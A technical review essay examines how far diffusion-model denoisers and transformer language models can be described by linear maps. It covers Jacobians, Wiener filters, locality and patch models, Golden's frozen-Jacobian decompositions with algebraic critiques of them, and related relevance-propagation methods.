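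The noise level is critical here too. At the last sampling step, using the row sums worked no better than marking the whole image as copied. Mahajan and colleagues chose intermediate noise levels using labelled examples of memorised images. They also needed a separate check for whether an image contained any copying, because some plain backgrounds also have low row sums. On Realistic Vision, another text-to-image model, this check made too many mistakes. With whole-image copies and ordinary images included, their method scored 0.849, against 0.951 for the best alternative.

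*What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?* (Humayun, Amara and colleagues, 2025) also compares the Jacobian with image quality, summarising the Jacobian's singular values in two numbers. Local scaling is the sum of their logarithms and measures how much the map expands volume. Local rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. Singular values of 3 and 1 give a local scaling of log 3, or about 1.10, and a local rank of about 1.75, whereas two equal values would give a local rank of 2.

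Humayun and colleagues treat these numbers as first-order approximations in Stable Diffusion. As local scaling increased, the diversity of the generated images rose and then fell. A score for how attractive the images were followed the same pattern, though it rose only slightly. They then trained a separate model to predict local scaling and used it to guide generation. Guiding toward higher scaling added background objects, while guiding toward lower scaling kept the focus on the subject. This intervention gives better evidence than the correlations do that local scaling is related to an image's content.

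Graikos and colleagues found larger leading eigenvalues in better generators, then trained models to have them. The stronger response helped only up to a point. A moderate target for the eigenvalues lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, from 59.8 to 54.4, but doubling the target gave 56.8.

Their training term uses the denoiser's error. For an ideal denoiser, the covariance of this error is the posterior covariance, so the error lies mostly along that covariance's leading eigenvectors. When they instead strengthened the response in every direction, a small two-dimensional model failed to learn its data.

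Graikos and colleagues warn that a model that had memorised a few images could have a huge eigenvalue and still generate poor images. Mahajan and colleagues, however, found small Jacobians in memorised regions. The two-valued pixel shows how both can happen. With σ = 0.3, the slope is about 11 halfway between the two stored values and almost 0 at each of them. The steep part must also be short because the output stays between −1 and 1, so a larger eigenvalue may come with a shorter linear range.

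### What an edit shows about the mechanism

A successful edit is an intervention showing that moving the noisy image in a certain direction changes the eyes, and that the Jacobian predicted this direction. It provides much less evidence about how the network produces eyes.

The range test covers the network's estimate after a single pass. LOCO Edit then runs the remaining sampling steps, which take the altered image through lower noise levels where the denoiser is less linear. The test at one noise level therefore doesn't establish that the final image changes in proportion to the push. Chen and colleagues show this proportional change in example images.

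The Jacobian also combines everything between input and output into one matrix, so it doesn't show which layers or attention heads were responsible. Two networks that work differently inside could have the same Jacobian. Learning about the mechanism requires changing a component and observing the effect, as An and colleagues did when they restricted attention to nearby positions.

The meaning of a direction may come mostly from the data. An ideal denoiser's leading directions depend only on which clean images are compatible with the noisy one, regardless of how the denoiser computes its estimate. If faces vary in eye width, any good enough denoiser should have a direction that changes eye width, provided its Jacobian is also close to the ideal one. Marking the eyes and choosing among five directions also makes a recognisable result more likely.

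One could check this by finding the main directions of variation in a set of centred face photographs, without using a network, and making the same edits with them. If they worked about as well, the edits would mostly reflect how faces vary. If LOCO Edit's directions worked much better, that would be evidence that the network's response to the particular photograph matters.

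## How much of a diffusion model does a single linear map per noise level capture?

A Jacobian describes a denoiser near one noisy image. Several groups have tested the stronger claim that, at a given noise level, a single matrix and a constant can approximate the denoiser on every image. Local linearity doesn't imply this, because the local maps may differ from image to image. A single map can't adapt its filters to the edges in each image, for example. But it would be a far simpler description of the denoiser than the network itself, because anyone could calculate it from the training images.

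### The best linear denoiser

Let C be the covariance matrix of the clean images in the data set, and suppose for now that the average image is zero. As before, a noisy image is y = x + n, where the noise n has standard deviation σ. We want the matrix W that minimizes the average of ‖Wy − x‖².

At the best W, the error Wy − x must be uncorrelated with y, because otherwise we could use the correlation to reduce the error further. This means that W E[yyᵀ] = E[xyᵀ]. The noise is independent of the image, so E[yyᵀ] = C + σ²I and E[xyᵀ] = C, which gives

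W = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹.

This is the Wiener filter. If the average image μ isn't zero, we subtract it first and add it back afterwards, so the full map is μ + W(y − μ).

The filter has the same eigenvectors as C, which are the principal components of the data, the main patterns in which the images differ. Along a component with variance v, the filter multiplies the noisy image by v/(v + σ²). At σ = 1, it keeps 0.8 of a component with variance 4 and about 0.01 of a component with variance 0.01. The earlier shrinkage factor, c²/(c² + σ²), used the amount of a pattern in one image, whereas the Wiener filter uses the average over all images.

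If the data are Gaussian, no denoiser does better, so researchers also call this map the Gaussian denoiser. For other data it can do much worse. The pixel that is either 1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so its Wiener filter multiplies y by 1/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.3 that factor is 0.92 and the mean squared error is 0.083, while the ideal denoiser's error is below 0.002. The ideal denoiser's slope also changes sharply with y, so the best global map approximates the local ones poorly.

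### Testing a denoiser for linearity

Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, tested how close a diffusion model's denoiser f is to linear by measuring the cosine of the angle between f(ay₁ + by₂) and af(y₁) + bf(y₂) for pairs of noisy images y₁ and y₂. They chose a and b with a² + b² = 1 so that the mixture had the same noise level as the two images. In well-trained models that generated new images, the average cosine was above 0.96 even for the worst choice of a and b.

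Models became more linear as the training set grew and they went from reproducing their training images to generating new ones. This happened on photographs of faces, animals and churches.

A network that memorises its training data must be strongly nonlinear. The denoiser with the lowest possible training error returns a weighted average of the training images, in which image x_i has a weight proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/(2σ²)) for noisy input y and noise level σ. At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image, so given a mixture of two noisy photographs, this denoiser returns some training image instead of a mixture of the two clean ones.

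The cosine is a lenient measure because it ignores length, so a denoiser that always returned the average training image would score a perfect 1. Li and colleagues also used a squared-error version, which doesn't have this problem, and again found that linearity increased with the size of the training set.

### Fitting a linear map to the network

Li and colleagues then fitted a matrix and a constant to the network's outputs at each of ten noise levels, a procedure they call linear distillation. They measured the root mean square difference between the fitted map and the network, with pixel values running from about −1 to 1.

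| Noise level | Error of the fitted map | Role in generating an image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | Below 0.05 | Coarse structure |
| 0.1 to 20 | Larger, with clear nonlinearity | Most of the recognisable content |
| 0.002 to 0.1 | Below 0.05 | Imperceptible detail |

The good fit at the lowest noise levels is weak evidence that a linear map captures what the network does, because there is hardly any noise to remove and both return their input almost unchanged. A single linear map approximates the network well at high noise and least well at intermediate noise, where the network contributes most to the generated sample.

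The fitted maps were very close to the Wiener filter, with a difference below 0.05 at all ten noise levels. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that diffusion models are biased towards learning the mean and covariance of their data. But the match by itself doesn't show that the network is nearly linear. With the means subtracted, the best linear fit to any function f is

E[f(y)yᵀ](C + σ²I)⁻¹.

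For an ideal denoiser, f(y) is the posterior mean, so E[f(y)yᵀ] = E[xyᵀ] = C and the linear fit is exactly the Wiener filter, no matter how nonlinear f is. For example, fitting a line to the two-valued pixel's sharply curved denoiser gives a slope of exactly 1/(1 + σ²).

The distance between the network and the Wiener filter is better evidence. At intermediate noise levels, this distance shrank when Li and colleagues used more training images or a smaller network. A large network trained on few images moved towards the Wiener filter for about 840 epochs, then away from it as it began to memorise. So training does seem to favour the linear solution, at least early on or when the network can't memorise.

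This may also help explain why networks trained on separate sets of faces generate nearly identical images, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues found. The covariance of face photographs hardly depends on which faces are in the set. When Li and colleagues generated images with Wiener filters alone, filters computed from 1,094 faces gave nearly the same results as filters computed from 35,000. Two networks that learn the covariance should therefore agree on the broad structure of an image. Their agreement on finer detail needs another explanation, because the Wiener filter doesn't produce it.

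### Skipping the first sampling steps

With a linear denoiser, one can solve the whole sampling process with a formula instead of running it step by step. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, show that lowering the noise from σ₁ to σ₂ multiplies the image's deviation from the mean, along a component of variance v, by

√((v + σ₂²)/(v + σ₁²)).

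Sampling starts from pure noise, typically at σ₁ = 80, so every component begins with a standard deviation of about 80. When the noise reaches zero, the components with variances 4 and 0.01 have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, as in the data. Each component takes shape mainly when the noise level is near that component's standard deviation in the data. Broad patterns in photographs vary the most, so a diffusion model settles the layout first and the details later.

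Wang and Vastola compared this Gaussian model with three pretrained networks, one each for faces, animals and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. At noise levels above 1.08, the Gaussian score explained over 99 percent of the network's score, measured by squared length. At high noise, this is weak evidence that the two denoisers agree, because the score is (f(y) − y)/σ² and the input y is far larger than the estimate f(y). At σ = 10, a denoiser that always returned zeros would still explain about 99.75 percent if clean pixels are typically about 0.5 from zero. The figure is more informative near σ = 1, although even there the test inputs were pure noise rather than noisy images.

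Comparing whole sampling runs gives more convincing evidence. Starting from the same noise, the formula's trajectory stayed close to the network's until the noise level had fallen to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 4.4 for the faces and animals. Wang and Vastola could therefore replace the first part of sampling with one evaluation of the formula and use the network for the rest. The table shows how this affected the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better.

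| Images | Noise level where the network takes over | Network evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 instead of 80 | 25 instead of 35 | 1.934 instead of 1.958 |
| Animals | 16.8 instead of 80 | 59 instead of 79 | 2.026 instead of 2.043 |
| Faces | 32.7 instead of 80 | 67 instead of 79 | 2.561 instead of 2.464 |

Skipping further made the images worse. On CIFAR-10, switching to the network at a noise level of 5.3 saved four more evaluations but raised the FID to 2.123. When Wang and Vastola used the formula all the way to the end, the images had much the same colours, background, layout and shading as the network's, but the formula predicted edges and textures less well.

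### Patches or pixel correlations?

A denoiser that minimised the training error exactly could only reproduce training images, so something must keep real networks from reaching that solution. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue that the architecture does this. In a convolutional network, an output pixel often depends only on a patch of nearby input pixels (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears (equivariance).

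Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser that obeys both constraints. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch in the training images, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. The result can therefore be a mosaic of patches from different training images. With a training set of one black image and one white image, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the method can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

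This denoiser is strongly nonlinear, because the weights depend exponentially on the input. It requires no training, but Kamb and Ganguli set the patch size at each noise level by comparison with trained networks. They then started the denoiser and a network from the same noise and compared the final images using r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than a constant. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 for two convolutional architectures on four data sets, although they had to drop equivariance for one architecture on faces. The denoiser also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These arise because the patches are small late in sampling, so distant parts of the image can't influence each other. For a network with attention layers, which aren't local, the median fell to 0.77.

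Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, explain locality by the correlations between pixels in the data, without referring to the architecture. Each row of the Wiener filter contains the weights used to compute one output pixel from all the input pixels. In ordinary photographs, a pixel is strongly correlated with its neighbours and only weakly with distant pixels, so the best linear filter relies mostly on the neighbours. As the noise decreases, a pixel's own value becomes more reliable and the filter narrows.

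On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a transformer had similar average Jacobians, and both resembled the Wiener filter. On centred faces, the pattern of sensitivity depended on the pixel's position. For example, a pixel near one eye was also sensitive to the other eye. In the most direct test, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image, so that all the pixels in the W were correlated. A convolutional network trained on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity, so its architecture didn't force it to be local.

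They also compared several methods of predicting a trained network's images, including their own, "correlation masks." It weights training images as the patch methods do but uses the Wiener filter to select the pixels to compare. "Flexible patches," by Niedoba and colleagues, doesn't require square patches.

| Prediction method | r² on CIFAR-10 | r² on faces | r² on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
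| Ideal denoiser for the training set | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Flexible patches | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Correlation masks | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, trained again | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Wiener filter beat the square patches on all three data sets. Lukoianov and colleagues write that it beat all the earlier methods, which is true of its mean squared error but not of its r² on CIFAR-10. A completely linear model without a trained network is therefore a strong baseline, but it is far from a full explanation, especially for the digits. Training the same network again gave almost the same digits, so the network consistently learns most of what the Wiener filter misses there.

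The square patches scored 0.30 on CIFAR-10 in this comparison but about 0.90 in Kamb and Ganguli's. The two groups trained different networks and used different sampling set-ups, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. So we can't tell from these numbers whether the linear account or the patch account is better in general.

The architecture matters too. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, the covariance matrix is shuffled to match, so the Wiener filter does exactly as well as before. But the convolutional networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did much worse on shuffled faces. Lukoianov and colleagues, in their revised abstract, describe the architecture's main role as capturing the locality already present in the data, which fits this result if some architectures capture it better than others.

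Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained versions of a standard convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. With three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, it generated new and fairly realistic faces. With four it mostly copied training images, and with two it produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces without changing the region of the input that could affect each output pixel. So neither the data's statistics nor locality alone can explain the results.

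### Same mean, same covariance

Levine and Weiss also prove that a diffusion model using the best linear denoiser for its training data generates samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data, even if the data are not Gaussian. This is because the best linear denoiser for the data is also the ideal denoiser for that Gaussian, and sampling with a distribution's ideal denoiser reproduces that distribution.

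Two data sets with the same mean and covariance therefore lead to the same samples, even if the data sets look very different. Levine and Weiss checked this in two dimensions, with one data set of two clusters and another of three. They then trained a linear denoiser on faces, generated a new data set with it, and trained a second linear denoiser on those images. Starting from the same noise, the two denoisers produced very similar images.

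For the two-valued pixel, the linear model generates values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. About 38 percent of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the data have no values. A similar problem affects edges in photographs. An edge requires the amounts of many principal components to be related in a particular way, but in a Gaussian distribution these amounts are independent. The model can therefore get the typical strength of every component right and still produce a blur where the edge should be.

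More flexible denoisers can use more information about the data. Levine and Weiss show that if a denoiser is a polynomial of degree d, the generated distribution depends only on the first 2d moments of the data, which are averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. For a linear denoiser, d = 1, so the generated distribution depends only on the data's mean and covariance.

### A different filter for each image

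A mixture of several Gaussians can improve on a single one. The ideal denoiser for such a mixture is a weighted average of linear maps, one Wiener filter for each Gaussian cluster, as in Chen and colleagues' simplified model. At low noise, one cluster usually gets nearly all the weight, so the denoiser in effect switches between linear maps. Wang and Vastola found that these mixtures matched trained networks better than a single Gaussian at most noise levels. At low noise, however, adding clusters helped only up to a point, about 100 clusters for CIFAR-10. With too many, the mixture came too close to memorising individual images, which the network didn't do.

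The Jacobians of trained networks also show at which noise levels a single linear map is not enough. Li and colleagues found that at noise levels from 10 to 80, the Jacobians' leading singular vectors matched the principal components of the whole data set. This fits the long linear ranges that Chen and colleagues measured at high noise, since a denoiser that applies nearly the same map everywhere stays close to linear as its input changes. Between 0.1 and 10, the singular vectors depended on the image and followed its contours, like the adaptive bases in smaller denoisers. Below 0.1, they showed no clear pattern.

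Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, built a denoiser in which one can see how the map comes to depend on the image. The denoiser describes an image as a sum of small features, mostly short oriented edges. The features are the columns of a matrix Φ, and a vector z, whose entries are mostly zero, gives the amount of each. A second matrix, M, records which features tend to occur together.

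Given a noisy image, the model repeatedly updates z, with a ReLU at each step, until it stops changing. Its output is Φz. Let A be the set of features with positive amounts. As long as that set stays the same, the output is an affine function of the noisy image, with Jacobian

J = Φ_A(Φ_AᵀΦ_A + σ²γM_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ,

where Φ_A and M_A contain only the entries for the active features and γ is a learned number that depends on the noise level. A change to the image first affects the active features that match it. It then spreads to other active features through the connections between them, while inactive features block it. After training on natural images, the excitatory connections in M mostly linked edges that lay along a common line, which lets the model complete a contour that noise has partly hidden.

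This Jacobian has the same form as the Wiener filter for images made only of the active features, with γM_A in place of the inverse covariance of the features' amounts. The model therefore applies something like a Wiener filter that varies with which features it detects in the image. A single map per noise level misses this variation because it applies the same filter to every image at that noise level.

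Yun and colleagues report that their model denoises far better than one without the connections in M and nearly as well as standard diffusion networks. They suggest that ordinary diffusion models work similarly, though similar outputs are only indirect evidence for this.

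## Can a transformer language model be written as a linear map of its input?

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding (3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta). Its layers turn the embeddings into an output embedding of the same length, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the output embedding into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B gives "most" the highest score.

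A transformer language model generally has no exact linear regions. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, nevertheless writes the output embedding for a single prompt as a sum of the input token embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. This formula is based on the one for bias-free denoisers, whose output equals their Jacobian times their input. Much less follows from the formula for language models, although the two look alike.

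### Freezing all but one path

The nonlinear steps in these models have a common form. Each one multiplies its input, or a linear function of it, by something that the model has also computed from the input. Normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its size. Swish and GELU multiply a number z by a gate, which for Swish is sigmoid(z). Attention multiplies value vectors, which are linear functions of its input, by attention weights. Golden's method keeps the first factor variable and freezes the second:

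1. Run the model on the prompt and note every normalisation factor, gate and attention weight.
2. Treat these numbers as constants. What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions.
3. Compute the Jacobian of that chain with respect to the embedding of each token.
4. Multiply each of these matrices by its token's embedding and add up the results.

With J⁺_i for the frozen Jacobian of token i and x_i for its embedding, the output is

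y = J⁺_0 x_0 + J⁺_1 x_1 + … + J⁺_k x_k.

In PyTorch, "detach" makes automatic differentiation treat a quantity as constant, so the method needs only a few code changes and no training. The model's output stays the same. The layers must have no additive constants, as is the case in many open models.

For example, a toy model might take two tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 4 and 2. An attention step gives the tokens weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and multiplies both values by 0.4, so it passes on 0.25 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 1. Swish multiplies this by its gate, sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.731. With the attention weights and the gate frozen at these values, the output is 0.073 times the first embedding plus 0.219 times the second. The tokens contribute 0.292 and 0.439, which add up to the model's output of 0.731.

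### An error at the level of rounding

Golden applied the method to models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest being Qwen 3 14B, and to versions of DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The first version of the paper reported a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision, and the later version reports less than 10⁻¹³ in double precision.

The error is smaller in double precision because that format keeps about 16 significant digits, while single precision keeps about 7. Apart from rounding, the error is zero by construction. Measuring it is a useful check that the code freezes every nonlinear term, but any transformer of this kind would pass, including one with random weights.

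The title also changed, from *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* to one that uses "equivalent" instead of "locally". Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear and states that the frozen Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance from the input. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper under the new title in October 2025, after open peer review.

For a prompt of eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the computation takes about 10 seconds and produces eight 3,072-by-3,072 matrices, or about 75 million numbers in total. The matrices for about 40 such prompts contain as many numbers as the model has weights, around three billion. An approximate method finds only the leading singular vectors and can handle longer prompts, up to 100 tokens for the top 16 vectors. Golden proposes computing these for many prompts and looking for patterns among them, which he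 describes as difficult but tractable.

### The frozen slope and the true slope

At x = 1, the gate in Swish is 0.731. Freezing it there gives the linear map "multiply by 0.731", which produces the correct output at x = 1. But the gate rises with x, so the true slope of Swish at that point is 0.928, which is the slope of the tangent line.

| | At x = 1 | At x = 1.1 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | 0.731 | 0.804 | 1.46 |
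| Tangent line | 0.731 | 0.824 | 1.66 |
| Swish | 0.731 | 0.825 | 1.76 |

Between x = 1 and x = 1.1, Swish rises by 0.094. The tangent at x = 1 predicts a rise of 0.093, and the frozen map predicts 0.073. As the step shrinks, the tangent's relative error approaches zero, but the frozen map's prediction stays about 21 percent too low. The frozen slope can even have the wrong sign, as at x = −2, where it is 0.12 and the true slope is −0.09.

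The frozen map gives the wrong response to a change of any size in the prompt, even a very small one, because part of the model's response comes from the factors that the map holds constant. The Jacobian of a bias-free ReLU network doesn't have this problem.

Normalisation is the extreme case. RMS normalisation divides a vector by r, the root mean square of its entries. For x = (3, 4), r is about 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling x doubles r, so the output stays the same. In symbols, f(αx) = f(x) for every positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1, the step that gave f(y) = J(y)y for homogeneous denoisers, now gives

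J(x)x = 0.

This is Euler's identity for a function that is homogeneous of order 0. The ordinary Jacobian of the normalisation therefore sends its own input to zero. Written out, it is

J(x) = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²),

which removes the component along x and scales the rest. Its first row at (3, 4) is about (0.181, −0.136), and 0.181 × 3 − 0.136 × 4 is zero up to rounding. Freezing r leaves "multiply by 1/r", which gives the right output at (3, 4) but twice the right output at (6, 8).

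Golden used the ordinary Jacobian as a baseline and found that its product with the input was far from the output. Euler's identity explains why the two could not match. If a transformer ends with RMS normalisation, then, ignoring the learned scaling of each entry, the ordinary Jacobian times the input is always perpendicular to the true output. The baseline's failure shows that the model isn't homogeneous of order 1, but not whether the ordinary Jacobian describes the model well near the prompt. Adding a constant to the baseline, as for a ReLU network with biases, gives J(x)x + (f(x) − J(x)x), which also reproduces the output perfectly.

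Golden argues that the neighbourhood of a prompt matters less for language models than for image models, because inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between them. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring very small changes to the input. But replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" is a large change, and it alters the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors, so the frozen map doesn't predict its effect either. Also, unlike the token embeddings, activations inside the model vary continuously.

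### What exactness proves

The objections here rest on elementary algebra and don't come from a published critique of the method. As with any pointwise formula, a trivial matrix does the same job. For a nonzero input x, it is

f(x)xᵀ / |x|².

With several tokens, one can give token i the matrix f(x)x_iᵀ / (|x_0|² + … + |x_k|²). Multiplying each x_i by its matrix and summing over tokens again gives the exact output. This works as well for a machine that looks up a random vector for every prompt as it does for a language model.

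The frozen Jacobian is a more natural choice than this matrix because it is made from the model's own weights, but it isn't unique either, since it depends on which factors are frozen. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing the first factor gives the map 2x₂, which attributes the whole output to x₂. Freezing the second gives 3x₁, which attributes all of it to x₁. Both maps give exactly 6 at this point, and so does any weighted average of the two.

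Llama's feedforward layers contain such a product, multiplying the entries of Swish(W1x) by the matching entries of W2x. Golden treats Swish(W1x) as the gate and freezes it, keeping W2x variable. One could equally well freeze W2x and the sigmoid inside Swish and keep W1x variable. This would give the same output but different matrices, which might have different singular vectors.

Freezing the attention weights preserves the information that moves between tokens but not what determines where it moves. For example, an attention head might copy either token A or token B depending on token C, while C's own value vector is zero. Changing C can then change the model's answer, but the frozen map gives C zero contribution through this head.

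A trivial choice of matrix can do as well at reconstruction as a good one, so the evidence for Golden's matrices has to come from tests that a trivial matrix would fail. The paper also reports results on the rank of the matrices, the meaning of their singular vectors, and a pilot experiment in steering.

### Ranks near one

Golden computed the stable rank of the frozen Jacobian for each token in 100 short phrases, such as "Should have known" and "To see". The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the first token, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's first token is a marker that opens every text, so its value doesn't describe any word in the phrases. Later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama.

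Golden concludes that these models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But the trivial matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|² has a stable rank of exactly 1, however complicated f is. A low rank at one input does reflect how the frozen weights combine, but it doesn't imply that the model's behaviour over many inputs is simple.

More than one direction can contribute substantially to the output even when the stable rank is near 1. With gains of 10 and 1, the stable rank is 1.01, the same as Qwen's average, but the two directions contribute equally if the embedding contains ten times as much of the second pattern as of the first. Finding out how many directions matter would require removing those with smaller gains and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

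In a later online comment, Golden writes that the dimensionality of the representation can be computed exactly because there are no higher-order terms. This is true of the frozen map, but the model itself has higher-order terms, which freezing removes before the dimensionality is computed.

### Reading the singular vectors

A right singular vector of a token's matrix is a pattern in the token's embedding, and Golden decodes it by finding the tokens whose embeddings are most similar to it. A left singular vector is a pattern in the output, and the model's unembedding converts it into tokens. For the Marin prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the right vectors gave variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. The left vectors gave possible next words, including "most" and "first".

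The trivial matrix would give similar results. Its only left singular vector is the output embedding, which by definition decodes to the most likely next tokens, and its right singular vector is the input. So if a matrix has one dominant direction, its leading singular vectors may look meaningful but contain no information beyond the prompt and the prediction.

The second and third singular vectors are more interesting, since a rank-one matrix has none. For "The broken", the second left vector in Qwen 3 included Chinese words for a window, a vase, a bicycle and a necklace. Golden sorted the results for the 100 phrases into several patterns:

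| Pattern | Phrases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both models' leading vectors contain common, grammatically likely next words | 21 |
| Llama's weaker vectors contain abstract concepts and Qwen's contain concrete ones | 14 |
| Qwen's weaker vectors contain related words in other languages | 38 |
| Qwen's weaker vectors contain fragments of words | 33 |

Each of these patterns fits fewer than half of the phrases. The first fits 21 percent, which is weak evidence for Golden's statement that both models use a similar hierarchical strategy, in which the leading vector encodes a grammatical scaffold and the others encode meaning.

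Golden also computed frozen Jacobians from the input to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the Marin prompt with "only", the vectors from early layers were unintelligible. Words connected with bridges, roads and exits were clear by layer 25, and "only" became prominent later. This shows something about the order of events inside the model, but one can decode a layer's activation directly, without any Jacobian, so it is unclear what the Jacobians add.

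Such lists can be interpreted in many ways. One vector from a late layer gave Kuwait, the Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa, and Golden describes the places in that layer as locations with notable bridges. A few layers earlier, the corresponding list included Saddam, Mosul and Elvis. Researchers could test whether the lists have the meanings attributed to them by asking people to match lists to prompts without telling them which belong together.

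### Steering with a matrix

The remaining test intervenes on the model. Golden took the prompt "The Golden Gate", which the models complete with "Bridge", and computed its frozen Jacobian up to an intermediate layer L. He then ran the model on an unrelated prompt and replaced that layer's activation with

λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺_L(x_steer) x_new,

where f_L(x_new) is the normal activation, x_steer is the Golden Gate prompt, and λ sets the mixture. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B now continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, asked to continue a sentence about a trip to New York, invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B put the bridge on a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon.

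Golden takes the experiment's success as validation that the frozen Jacobian captures real semantic representations, and in his comment he attributes that success to the matrices being exact rather than approximate. But each matrix is exact only when multiplied by the embeddings of the prompt it came from. The experiment multiplies a matrix from one prompt by the embeddings of another, and nothing guarantees any particular result in that case.

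A simpler explanation is that the method amounts to adding a fixed vector to the activation, which is how researchers usually steer language models. If a matrix has one dominant direction, with gain s, input pattern v and output pattern u, then multiplying it by any new embedding x gives roughly s(v · x)u, which is always a multiple of u. The intermediate-layer matrices have higher ranks than the final ones, so this explanation may be incomplete. Steering with the Golden Gate activation itself would be the obvious comparison. Golden presents the work as a pilot, with one example for each model and no success rate.

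Golden, Sandler and York (2025) ran a stronger test in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*. They trained bias-free networks on simulated genetic data in which the effect of each gene variant on a trait was known. Averaging the Jacobian over the test data accurately recovered the effects of single variants. Averaging it over the possible combinations of two variants recovered how strongly they interacted. However, these were ReLU networks, so their Jacobians gave true slopes without freezing. The result supports using Jacobians in piecewise-linear networks but leaves open whether they work as well in language models.

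### Frozen attention before 2025

The idea of holding attention weights constant is older. Elhage, Nanda and others used it in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied small transformers made only of attention layers. An attention head adds to the activation at position j the sum over i of

p_ij W_O W_V x_i,

where x_i is the activation at position i, p_ij is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. With the weights p_ij fixed, this is linear in the activations. A second product of matrices, from the head's queries and keys, determines the scores from which the model computes p_ij.

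Golden presents his method as an extension of this work to models with feedforward and normalisation layers, but the extension loses a valuable description of individual heads that holds across prompts. The product W_O W_V is the same for every prompt, so it describes what a head copies whenever it attends to a token, and the query-key product describes where the head tends to attend. Golden's matrices combine all heads and layers, and must be recomputed for each prompt. Elhage and colleagues froze attention to study one part of the mechanism, and analysed attention separately.

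Researchers who explain individual predictions arrived at almost the same procedure as Golden through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP passes a model's score backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the units so that the total stays the same, until each input feature has a share. Gradient times input divides the score in this way in a bias-free ReLU network.

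In transformers it breaks down, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where. In an attention head, gradient times input counts both the values and their effect on the weights, so the shares can add up to more or less than they should. At a normalisation layer that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the fraction of the total that survives is

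ε / (ε + variance),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only about one part in 100,000 gets through. This is Euler's identity again, since without ε the fraction would be zero.

Their remedy was to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, using the same "detach" command, and then compute gradient times input as usual. Golden's papers don't cite this work. His additions are the treatment of gates, the use of whole matrices instead of a single score, and the application to large language models. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out that these propagation rules match the way Elhage and colleagues linearised transformers.

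Besides checking that the shares add up, Ali and colleagues added or removed input features in the order each explanation method ranked them, and recorded how the model's output changed. Their method did better than existing ones in most cases, on tasks that included classifying film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules. Unlike a reconstruction, this is evidence that the frozen gradient ranks features usefully, but it doesn't validate the exact size of each contribution.

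*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers left out the feedforward blocks. The standard LRP rule for an activation function passes the relevance through unchanged. For Swish, this is the same as freezing the gate, because gradient times input keeps its total across Swish only if the slope equals output divided by input, and Swish(z)/z is sigmoid(z), which is 0.731 at z = 1. The LRP literature and Golden therefore handle this step the same way.

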